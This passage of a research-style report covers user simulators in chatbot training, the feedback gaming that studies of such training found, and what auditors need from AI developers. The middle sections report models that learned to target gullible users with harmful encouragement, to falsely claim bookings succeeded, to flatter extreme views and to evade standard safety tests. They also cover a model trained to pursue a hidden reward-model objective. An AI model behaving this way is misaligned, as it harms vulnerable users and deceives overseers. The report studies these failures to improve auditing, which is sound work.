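Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from running a role-playing simulator on a better model. With two newer Qwen models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, against 57.7% before, although the assistant from the larger new model narrowly beat the one from the smaller (53.3 ± 2.7%). Size helped more clearly with trained simulators. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%, mostly in the step from 14 to 32. The researchers suggest that a larger trained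 model learns real users' habits more accurately from the logs, while a larger role-playing model only writes more fluently.

### Testing with an unfamiliar simulator

Developers who train with a simulator often test with the same one. If Suh and colleagues had done only that, they would have ranked the four simulators in exactly the wrong order. The scores in the table's fourth column fall from 88.5 to 82.5 as the WildBench results rise, because any assistant scores well with a cooperative simulated user.

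For a fairer test, they built another trained simulator from later WildChat conversations, most of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, and used it only for testing. The assistants ranked in the same order with it as on WildBench. A role-playing simulator would have been a poor choice for this test. When the simplest one played the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5, almost the same as the 88.7 for the assistant trained with the first trained simulator.

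When a trained simulator played the user, the assistants' scores fell in later turns, and they fell faster for the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator than for the other assistant. The gap between the two stayed about the same over the conversation when a role-playing simulator played the user.

Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar simulator can show whether it has adapted too closely to one simulated user, but not whether it has adapted to the judges. In such a test, the assistant trained with simple role-playing scored 12 points higher than the starting assistant, yet people had no preference between them. Part of that gain may reflect the biases of the two judges, which had also supplied the assistant's reward.

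Suh and colleagues also checked whether easily computed measures of how closely simulators resemble people could replace this work. Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages were close in meaning to real ones, when their message lengths were similar to people's, and when they ended conversations at the right time. Matching people's word length or capitalisation made no apparent difference. Some of these patterns could be due to chance, because only a handful of simulators were compared.

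### How far the result extends

The experiment used small assistants and open-ended chat in English, and AI judges decided what counted as a good answer. A current commercial model might already cope with vague or impatient users and gain less from training with them. A trained simulator may also become less realistic as the assistant's training goes on. This one learned from people's reactions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the assistant may start to write answers unlike any those people saw. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from partway through real ones and keeping them short, though the assistant would then have less chance to learn to plan ahead.

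The size of the effect also depends on the setup. Naous and colleagues, whose 2026 simulator both writes the user's messages and rates the assistant, followed a similar procedure with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. When an AI judge supplied the reward, the assistant met 39.8% of the WildBench requirements after training with a role-playing simulator and 40.6% after training with a trained simulator, a gap of less than one point. The gap was about five points (37.8% and 42.9%) in the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size and gave both simulators real opening messages. The gap could be smaller because Naous and colleagues used much smaller simulators, with four billion parameters, or because they rewarded each answer separately instead of the whole conversation. They didn't test the assistants with people.

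Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, studied agents of the kind that τ-bench tests. They point out that replacing one simulator with another changes what the user knows, wants and does all at once. To change only one thing, they kept the simulated customer and deleted some of its sentences before the agent saw them, as if the line were bad. Let $P(A \to B)$ be the success rate of an agent trained with user $A$ and tested with user $B$, where $S$ is the customer with complete replies and $W$ is the same customer with about 40% of sentences missing. For a four-billion-parameter agent on a successor to τ-bench,

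$$P(S \to W) - P(S \to S) = 41.2 - 53.9 = -12.7$$

$$P(W \to W) - P(S \to W) = 39.2 - 41.2 = -2.0$$

The missing sentences lowered the agent's score by 12.7 points. Training with them recovered none of that loss, and the same was true across two benchmarks and two sizes of agent after allowing for chance. Prompting the agent to expect incomplete replies made it ask for missing information five times as often on one benchmark but barely changed its success. On that benchmark, a two-billion-parameter agent trained and tested with incomplete replies succeeded 76.8% of the time under a new training method that gives credit to individual turns, compared with 72.0% under the standard method. Training with difficult users may therefore help only if the training method can identify which of the agent's actions worked.

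Bao and colleagues also found that three training runs with identical settings could differ by 6.1 points. In an early trial, two agents were trained with different simulators. After four passes through the data, each did better with its own simulator, but the reverse was true after eight. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator from each starting model, so their intervals cover chance differences between participants or tasks but not between training runs. But they got the same ranking of simulators from a second, smaller starting model, which makes it less likely that the ranking was due to luck.

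### Training on recorded conversations instead

A developer with enough logs to train a simulator could instead use the logs directly, without simulating users. In the version that Suh and colleagues tested, the assistant reads a real conversation up to some point and writes the next answer, and the judges score it. The conversation ends with that answer because no user replies.

On WildBench, using no simulated user worked about as well as using the trained simulator, with a win rate of 49.3 ± 2.8% in a direct comparison. It beat all three kinds of role-playing, the most common way of simulating users, winning between 57% and 63% of the time.

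WildBench favours this method because its tasks have the same form as the training. When simulated users held whole conversations with the two assistants, the one that had learned from the trained simulator scored higher every time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. In principle, a simulator should help most with actions whose benefit comes later. A clarifying question, for example, may score poorly as an answer but lead to a better one. Nobody has yet compared the two assistants in tests with people, so the case for simulation over recorded conversations rests on that small difference in scores from AI judges.

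### When the simulated user supplies the reward

So far, the judges have been separate from the user. When the user's own reaction is the reward, an assistant can get more reward by changing that reaction than by helping. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama 3 8B, now an old model. Over several rounds, simulated users talked to the model and gave it good or bad ratings, and training pushed it towards the behaviour that had earned good ratings.

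| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
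| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had been through safety training and at the start almost never showed the harmful behaviour, except sometimes in the advice setting. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible. Only 2% still rewarded the model for encouraging harmful urges, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges and to give everyone else ordinary advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could identify these users from other clues.

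A simple example shows why training would produce this. Suppose that 2% of users always reward encouragement and the rest always reward sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets good ratings from 98% of users, while one that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards gets them from 100%. The extra reward is small, but the model loses no reward by treating the groups differently.

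The model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as it had before training on two standard sycophancy tests and a standard toxicity test, whose questions contain few of the clues that set off the behaviour. An AI judge that read conversations like those in training could recognise open encouragement of drug use or violence, but often missed the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. Outsiders would need access to the training prompts to run this check.

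Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before the model learned from them often helped. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was worse at catching.

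The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to whether its advice was harmful. When the researchers had the model reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

### Did the researchers invent the problem?

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues wrote simulated users who reward harmful behavior and then found that the model behaved harmfully. They accept that these users' ratings don't represent most people's, but reply that the result requires only a small minority of users who like having their views confirmed, rate an answer before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the assistant has done.

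This reply is convincing for the booking setting, where anyone who can't see the error might thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist. It is less convincing for the therapy setting, where every conversation was about a harmful urge, so the 2% is a share of those conversations and not of all a chatbot's users. Simulated users also rate every conversation, while real users rarely rate anything. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users when their ratings are plentiful and consistent, but it doesn't estimate how often real ratings are both.

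Williams and colleagues didn't train on real people's ratings, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite the study by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models persuaded human evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the effect of real users' feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the one trained most strongly for hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline, but its score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Sometimes it kept saying goodbye to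 users who hadn't finished. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where training a model to please users could do the most damage.

So models can game real feedback, though saying goodbye too often is far milder than encouraging drug use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports something closer to the original worry, that real users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning they might weaken a person's judgement or control. Training on those ratings would give a model some incentive to produce more such conversations. OpenAI suspects that thumbs ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in a similar way.

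El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the closest later experiment with simulated people. They trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then had GPT-4o check the output for five kinds of harmful content. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. Some of the increases were large only in relative terms. For example, false claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people preferred that model's new pitches to its old ones in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so its success with simulated customers carried over to real ones. But so few of the pitches contained false claims that most of this preference must have come from something else.

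None of these studies checked whether models treat a vulnerable minority of users differently from everyone else. They make it more plausible that training on user feedback rewards bad behaviour, but the evidence that a model can target 2% of users still comes from simulated ratings.

### How to run the audit

An auditor with access to a developer's training system could repeat the controlled swap on a current model. Every run would start from the same assistant and use the same judges, prompts and amount of training. One group of runs would use the developer's own simulator, a second would use a simulator trained on real conversations, and a third would use only recorded conversations. Each group needs more than one run, since runs with the same setup can differ by several points. The auditor should compare the groups at several stages of training.

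If the simulator also supplies the reward, the auditor should test its messages and its ratings separately. Naous and colleagues kept their simulator's messages and took the reward either from its own ratings or from an outside judge. The assistants met 41.4% and 41.1% of the WildBench requirements, so the source of the reward hardly mattered in that case. But the simulator's ratings of other conversations correlated only 0.38 with people's, so the auditor shouldn't use such ratings to measure satisfaction.

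The auditor would then test each assistant with every simulator, including one the developer never used for training or for deciding when to stop training. New judges should score these conversations, because the old judges may favour habits they rewarded during training.

The next test, with people, should measure more than which assistant they prefer, since they may prefer one that misleads them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. An auditor could take both measurements on an assistant before and after training.

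Averages would hide the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. If a model misleads 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations would typically include only two with those users, and has a 13% chance of including none ($0.98^{100}$). Breaking down a small study's results by group afterwards doesn't solve this. Splitting the 283 participants in Suh and colleagues' study into five equal groups would widen the margins of error from about 4 points to about 9, too wide to detect an eight-point gain in any one group.

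An efficient test is to write pairs of conversations that make the same request but differ in one fact about the user, such as whether they live alone or depend heavily on the chatbot, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues used such a pair to illustrate their result. An auditor who doesn't know which users might be at risk can pick out training conversations that earned a high reward but that an independent judge considers harmful, have people read them, and check what the users in them have in common.

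## What developers disclose, what the law requires and what an auditor needs to see

Most of the tests described so far need something that only the developer has, such as individual labels, the reward model or the simulator's prompt. Researchers have mostly run these tests on public datasets and small open models. Whether anyone could run them on a leading chatbot depends on what its developer publishes, what regulators can demand and what the developer agrees to show an auditor privately.

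### What 13 companies disclosed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had made public about its main model. The average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added four companies that all scored poorly. Even so, seven of the nine companies assessed in both years scored lower. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

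Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquired its training data. IBM met all 12, AI21 Labs met 11 and Writer met seven. Google and Meta each met four, and Anthropic met three. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek each met two, and OpenAI met one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. Seven of the 12 indicators directly concern annotators, users and synthetic data (data that an AI model generates).

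| Did the company disclose | IBM | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied its new human-made data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Its instructions to data workers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Their pay, location and protections | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| What generated its synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The purpose of the synthetic data | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
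| Which products supplied user data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| How it tells users about this | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In 2024 Meta disclosed instructions for creating data, but in 2025 it did not. At least seven of the 13 companies therefore published no instructions that met the Index's standard, although instructions determine what a label means.

The scores are for models that the companies and researchers chose in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. The scores also depend partly on whether a company made the effort to write its own report, in which it could disclose new information. For the six companies that didn't, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers had to rely on published material.

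A company can also earn a point for an unverified statement. It can earn the point for pay and working conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know them. The indicators cover only the five largest sources of each kind of data by volume, so a small set of preference labels could go unmentioned. Even a small set can matter, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing a thousand labels. No indicator specifically covers the reward model, the AI judge or the simulated user.

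### What the companies wrote

The companies' answers are more informative than the scores. Anthropic said that human-made data came from its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details were proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company describing crowdworkers who help "through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic was therefore still paying people for preference judgements, but it named no vendor, country or rate of pay. It had published instructions for annotators in earlier research, but the Index gave no credit for these because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them.

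When asked about its instructions and its treatment of data workers, Google didn't provide the instructions. It described practices it had helped to develop, following a white paper by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. These include giving workers "verified instructions" and paying them above the local living wage. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* also shows that small details of wording affect a score. Google did not get the point for listing its methods of acquiring data because it introduced the list with "for example", which left open whether the list was complete.

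Google disclosed more about synthetic data. It said that models from the Gemini 1.5 and 2 families generated some of the data, which could include text conversations. It obtained prompts for improving reward models and for reinforcement learning "through model-model interactions". Of the four companies' answers described here, Google's comes closest to disclosing a simulated user. A Gemini model may have played the user, but an auditor would still need to see that model's instructions and some of the conversations.

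OpenAI's system card for o3, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This phrase groups together users, trainers and researchers, whose judgements call for different checks. The company answered "Not disclosed" to the more specific questions about human-made, synthetic and user data.

Terms of service sometimes reveal more than technical documents. Mistral doesn't discuss its training datasets, but its terms, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, list when it trains on users' data. One case is when people on certain plans haven't opted out. Another is when someone using its chatbot, Le Chat, gives feedback, for which the clause mentions no opt-out. An auditor would learn from this that end-user feedback may enter training, but not which models it trained or how much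 weight it had.

Security failures can also reveal information about annotators. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on one of Anthropic's risk reports and describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The figure of 133 million gives some idea of how much work contractors do on these platforms, but not of how many chats produced preference labels.

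The Index doesn't cover NVIDIA, which declined to take part, but NVIDIA's Nemotron reports name the model that simulated the user in some of its training data, and the documentation for its HelpSteer3 dataset describes the annotators and their guidelines. An auditor would learn more about annotators and simulated users from those documents than from most of the 13 companies' answers.

### Open preference data

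Lambert reports that, as of 2026, few if any open models come with all their human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can therefore study many preference datasets and many models, but rarely a current model together with all the human judgements that shaped it.

Each public resource leaves out part of the process. PRISM and Community Alignment describe their annotators in detail, but they are research datasets, not records of how a company trained a particular chatbot. HelpSteer3 is closer to actual practice, though NVIDIA also used newly collected preferences to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. Tülu 3's preference data is public, but GPT-4o supplied ratings for it.

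Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't fill this gap. Anyone can then run the model and examine its internal activations, but the weights don't include the labels. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their models in the Index, yet Alibaba and DeepSeek each met only two of the 12 indicators on acquiring data, and Meta met four.

According to Lambert, vendors' default contract terms often prohibit customers from releasing the data they buy. A developer that wanted to publish its labels would have to negotiate permission before buying them. Even a fairly small contract costs about $500,000, so a developer may also not want to give the data to competitors.

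Under a typical contract, a vendor delivers labeled data to the developer in weekly batches over about six weeks. They refine the goals and methods in the first weeks, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. The final dataset can therefore look more consistent than the process that produced it, so an auditor should ask for the rejected batches and for the changes in instructions between weeks.

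Developers prefer labels on answers from their own recent models because models differ in how they answer. A public dataset therefore has limited value for training a different model. As a compromise, a developer could release its labels after replacing the model, when the labels have lost much of their commercial value. The delay would make the audit less useful for protecting current users, but researchers could at least check the developer's earlier claims.

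Human labels are expensive, so many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. The human judgements then come from whoever built the AI judge or reward model, and the team may know little about those judgements. The team's auditor would have to obtain records from another company.

Published instructions can also disappear. OpenAI released its full instructions to the InstructGPT labellers in 2022, when companies normally kept such documents private, and later deleted them. Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy. An auditor should save a dated copy of anything a developer publishes.

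### What the laws require

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed several AI transparency laws, but mostly with copyright or catastrophic risks in mind. The table shows how far these laws cover the material a preference auditor would need.

| Law | Preference labels | Annotators' instructions | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: public summary | As a general kind of data | No | As a source of synthetic data |
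| EU AI Act: Commission's powers | On request | Probably, on request | Probably, on request |
| California's AB 2013 | Types of label | No | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary must follow a template from the Commission's AI Office, which has sections for public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, users' data and synthetic data, but no separate section for commissioned human judgements. Google's July 2026 summary for Gemini describes how its web crawlers behave, when they collected data and what kinds of content they found. It mentions "human-preference data" but gives no comparable detail about annotators.

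Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to make training data more transparent, and they aligned the Index's indicators with the template. One of the Index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act, so the team isn't entirely independent of the policy. Their expectation is reasonable for web-crawled and licensed data, but a developer can probably complete the template without revealing any of its instructions to annotators.

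The Commission can obtain much more information than the public can. Developers must keep technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their data, the main design choices in training, and what they designed the model to optimise for. A regulator could reasonably ask about annotators and simulated users under those headings, though the Act mentions neither. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its evaluations can include access to source code as well as queries to the model. Any findings about preference data could remain confidential.

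AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific about labels. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, and fine-tuning counts as training under the law. They must disclose whether they bought or licensed the data, whether they modified it and whether they used synthetic data. For a dataset with labels, they must also describe the types of label, and an entry such as "human preferences between pairs of answers" would probably be enough. The law doesn't require developers to say who made the choices or what they told those people.

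SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply mainly to large developers of the most advanced models and concern severe risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its specific whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees who work on severe risks, who would rarely include an annotator at an outside vendor. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

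Illinois goes further and will be the first US state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits might include preference data if a developer's safety framework relied on it, for example by citing human judgements as evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests. Otherwise an auditor would have little reason to examine the dataset. A sycophantic chatbot could do widespread harm without causing any single event that counts as a critical incident.

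### What an auditor learns from more access

An auditor can check public documents for omissions and contradictions, but cannot use them to verify that annotators followed the published instructions. With query access, an auditor can measure a model's behaviour directly by sending it prompts and reading its answers. Five companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits for this. An auditor could use the credits to find out whether a chatbot endorses false beliefs, but not whether it learned to do so from annotators' preferences, since Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy in their models preceded preference training.

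With the dataset, an auditor can test whether labels are stable and which features they reward. Christian and colleagues found different values in reward models trained on the same labels, so the dataset can't show exactly what a reward model learned. To measure that, the auditor needs scores from the reward model itself. The developer could provide them without handing over the model's weights, by letting the auditor submit pairs of answers and returning only the scores. The auditor would also need answers from the base model to calculate how training might change behaviour.

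An auditor needs new training runs to answer some causal questions, such as whether a different simulated user would have produced a different assistant. Sometimes saved versions of the model from each training stage are enough. Comparing them can show when a behaviour appeared and takes much less compute than repeating the training, but it can't separate the effects of two changes made in the same stage.

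*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on the access an auditor needs. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models favour. They first trained it on invented documents describing reward models' biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents.

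Four teams who knew nothing about this objective looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining the model's internal features and prompting it in unusual ways.

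Four teams are too few to establish how much each kind of access contributed, especially since the successful teams had both weights and data. The invented documents also described the biases openly, whereas a bias in a real preference dataset might exist only as a slight pattern across thousands of labels. Still, the experiment shows that a team of capable researchers can miss an objective when it has only query access, so finding no problem in such an audit is weak evidence that the training rewarded the right things.

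METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed in two 2026 reviews of Anthropic how private evidence can change an assessment. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, METR believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

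For its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check most of the basis for METR's published conclusion.

Both reviews show that a company can give outsiders confidential evidence and still let them publish criticism, although neither was about annotators or simulated users. An audit of preferences could work the same way, provided the auditor can state publicly what it asked for, what it received and what the developer removed from the final report.

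Such access to training data is rare. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company in the Index to give outsiders, such as auditors, access to its training data. IBM was also the only one to describe the data well enough for researchers to replicate it.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies most often object that the information is a trade secret. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic gave a standard answer about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. The objection is reasonable for preference data, which is expensive and affects how a chatbot comes across. A rival could also copy detailed instructions or the written principles for an AI judge. The objection is much less convincing for the countries where annotators live or the share of labels the developer discarded.

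IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and remain in business. Disclosure might harm OpenAI or Google more, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value knowing how a supplier built its model. One company declined to take part in the Index, arguing that such transparency isn't appropriate for firms that serve businesses, but the three companies with the highest scores all serve businesses. For material that is valuable to competitors, confidential access is better than publication.

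Google also argues that detailed reporting would create a security risk by giving attackers a roadmap to "reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". An attacker who knew which websites Google used could alter their pages. To corrupt preference labels, an attacker would usually have to become an annotator or recruit one, and a list of vendors would help with that. Vendors' contractors have misused Anthropic's models, so these workplaces can be a weak point.

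That is a good reason to keep vendors' names and systems out of public documents, but not to withhold them from an auditor. Secrecy also creates a security risk, because outsiders who don't know how a process works are less likely to notice when it fails. Companies can also describe their security in general terms. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about how they protect their models' weights to earn credit for that indicator.

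Annotators have their own interest in privacy. A pseudonym may not protect someone whose record also gives their country, age, gender and education, because in a dataset as varied as PRISM, some combinations of these details probably describe only one person. Records of breaks, speed and exposure to distressing prompts could also harm workers if an employer used them to decide whom to dismiss. A developer could publish totals for larger groups, let auditors examine individual records securely, and tell annotators before they start work how their records will be used and shared. Privacy doesn't justify withholding instructions or pay rates, which needn't identify anyone.

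Another objection is that people will game any test they know about. An annotator who knows which items will reappear can remember the first answer, and a developer who has the auditor's simulator can train an assistant to do well with it. If users knew that thumbs-up ratings counted heavily in training, an organised group could try to push a chatbot towards its views. Auditors can reduce these risks by publishing their methods in advance and withholding the test items, judges and simulators until the audit is over. They should use new ones for the next audit.

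The cost of an audit depends on the test. If a developer spent an entire $500,000 contract on labels, repeating 5% of them would add about $25,000. Keeping the individual labels as well as the merged ones costs almost nothing. An auditor can check many claims with a sample. If none of 300 randomly chosen labels breaks a rule, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all labels do ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The auditor has to draw the sample, because a developer could choose 300 labels that follow the rules.

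Checking samples won't reveal very rare problems, and training experiments are expensive near the scale of a commercial model. An auditor could begin with a smaller model from the same developer, using the same labels and simulator, and ask for a larger run only if the small one revealed a problem. NVIDIA's engineers found that larger models exploit weaknesses in reward models more often, so the smaller model's results might not carry over. Staff time is also limited. One company told the Index that its team was too busy to prepare a report, though participants had at least four weeks to do so.

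Anthropic said in its answers about licensed data that disclosing the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true, and it would also be true of disclosing a long list of annotation vendors if nobody could use the list to test anything. Disclosure is most useful when it answers a particular question. The table below gives the least access that could answer each question, assuming the developer's records are accurate. Verifying those records would take more, such as interviews with annotators or documents from the vendor.

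| Audit question | Least access that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who judged the answers, and what did the developer tell them? | A published record with dated instructions |
| Does the chatbot endorse users' false beliefs? | Query access |
| Does it treat users differently when one fact about them changes? | Query access, with training conversations to suggest which facts to test |
| Would annotators make the same choices again? | The dataset, with pseudonyms and repeated items |
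| Did the developer remove a minority's judgements? | The dataset before merging, including discarded labels and the reasons for discarding them |
| Which features of an answer do the labels reward? | The dataset, with both answers in each pair |
| Would training against the reward increase agreement with false beliefs? | Scores from the reward model and sample answers from the base model |
| Did a reward model's bias come from the labels or from its starting model? | The dataset and permission to train a second reward model from a different starting model |
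| At which stage of training did a behaviour appear? | Query access to saved versions of the model from each stage |
| Do simulated users behave like real ones? | Simulated conversations and comparable real ones |
| Did the choice of simulated user change the assistant? | New training runs that change only the simulated user |
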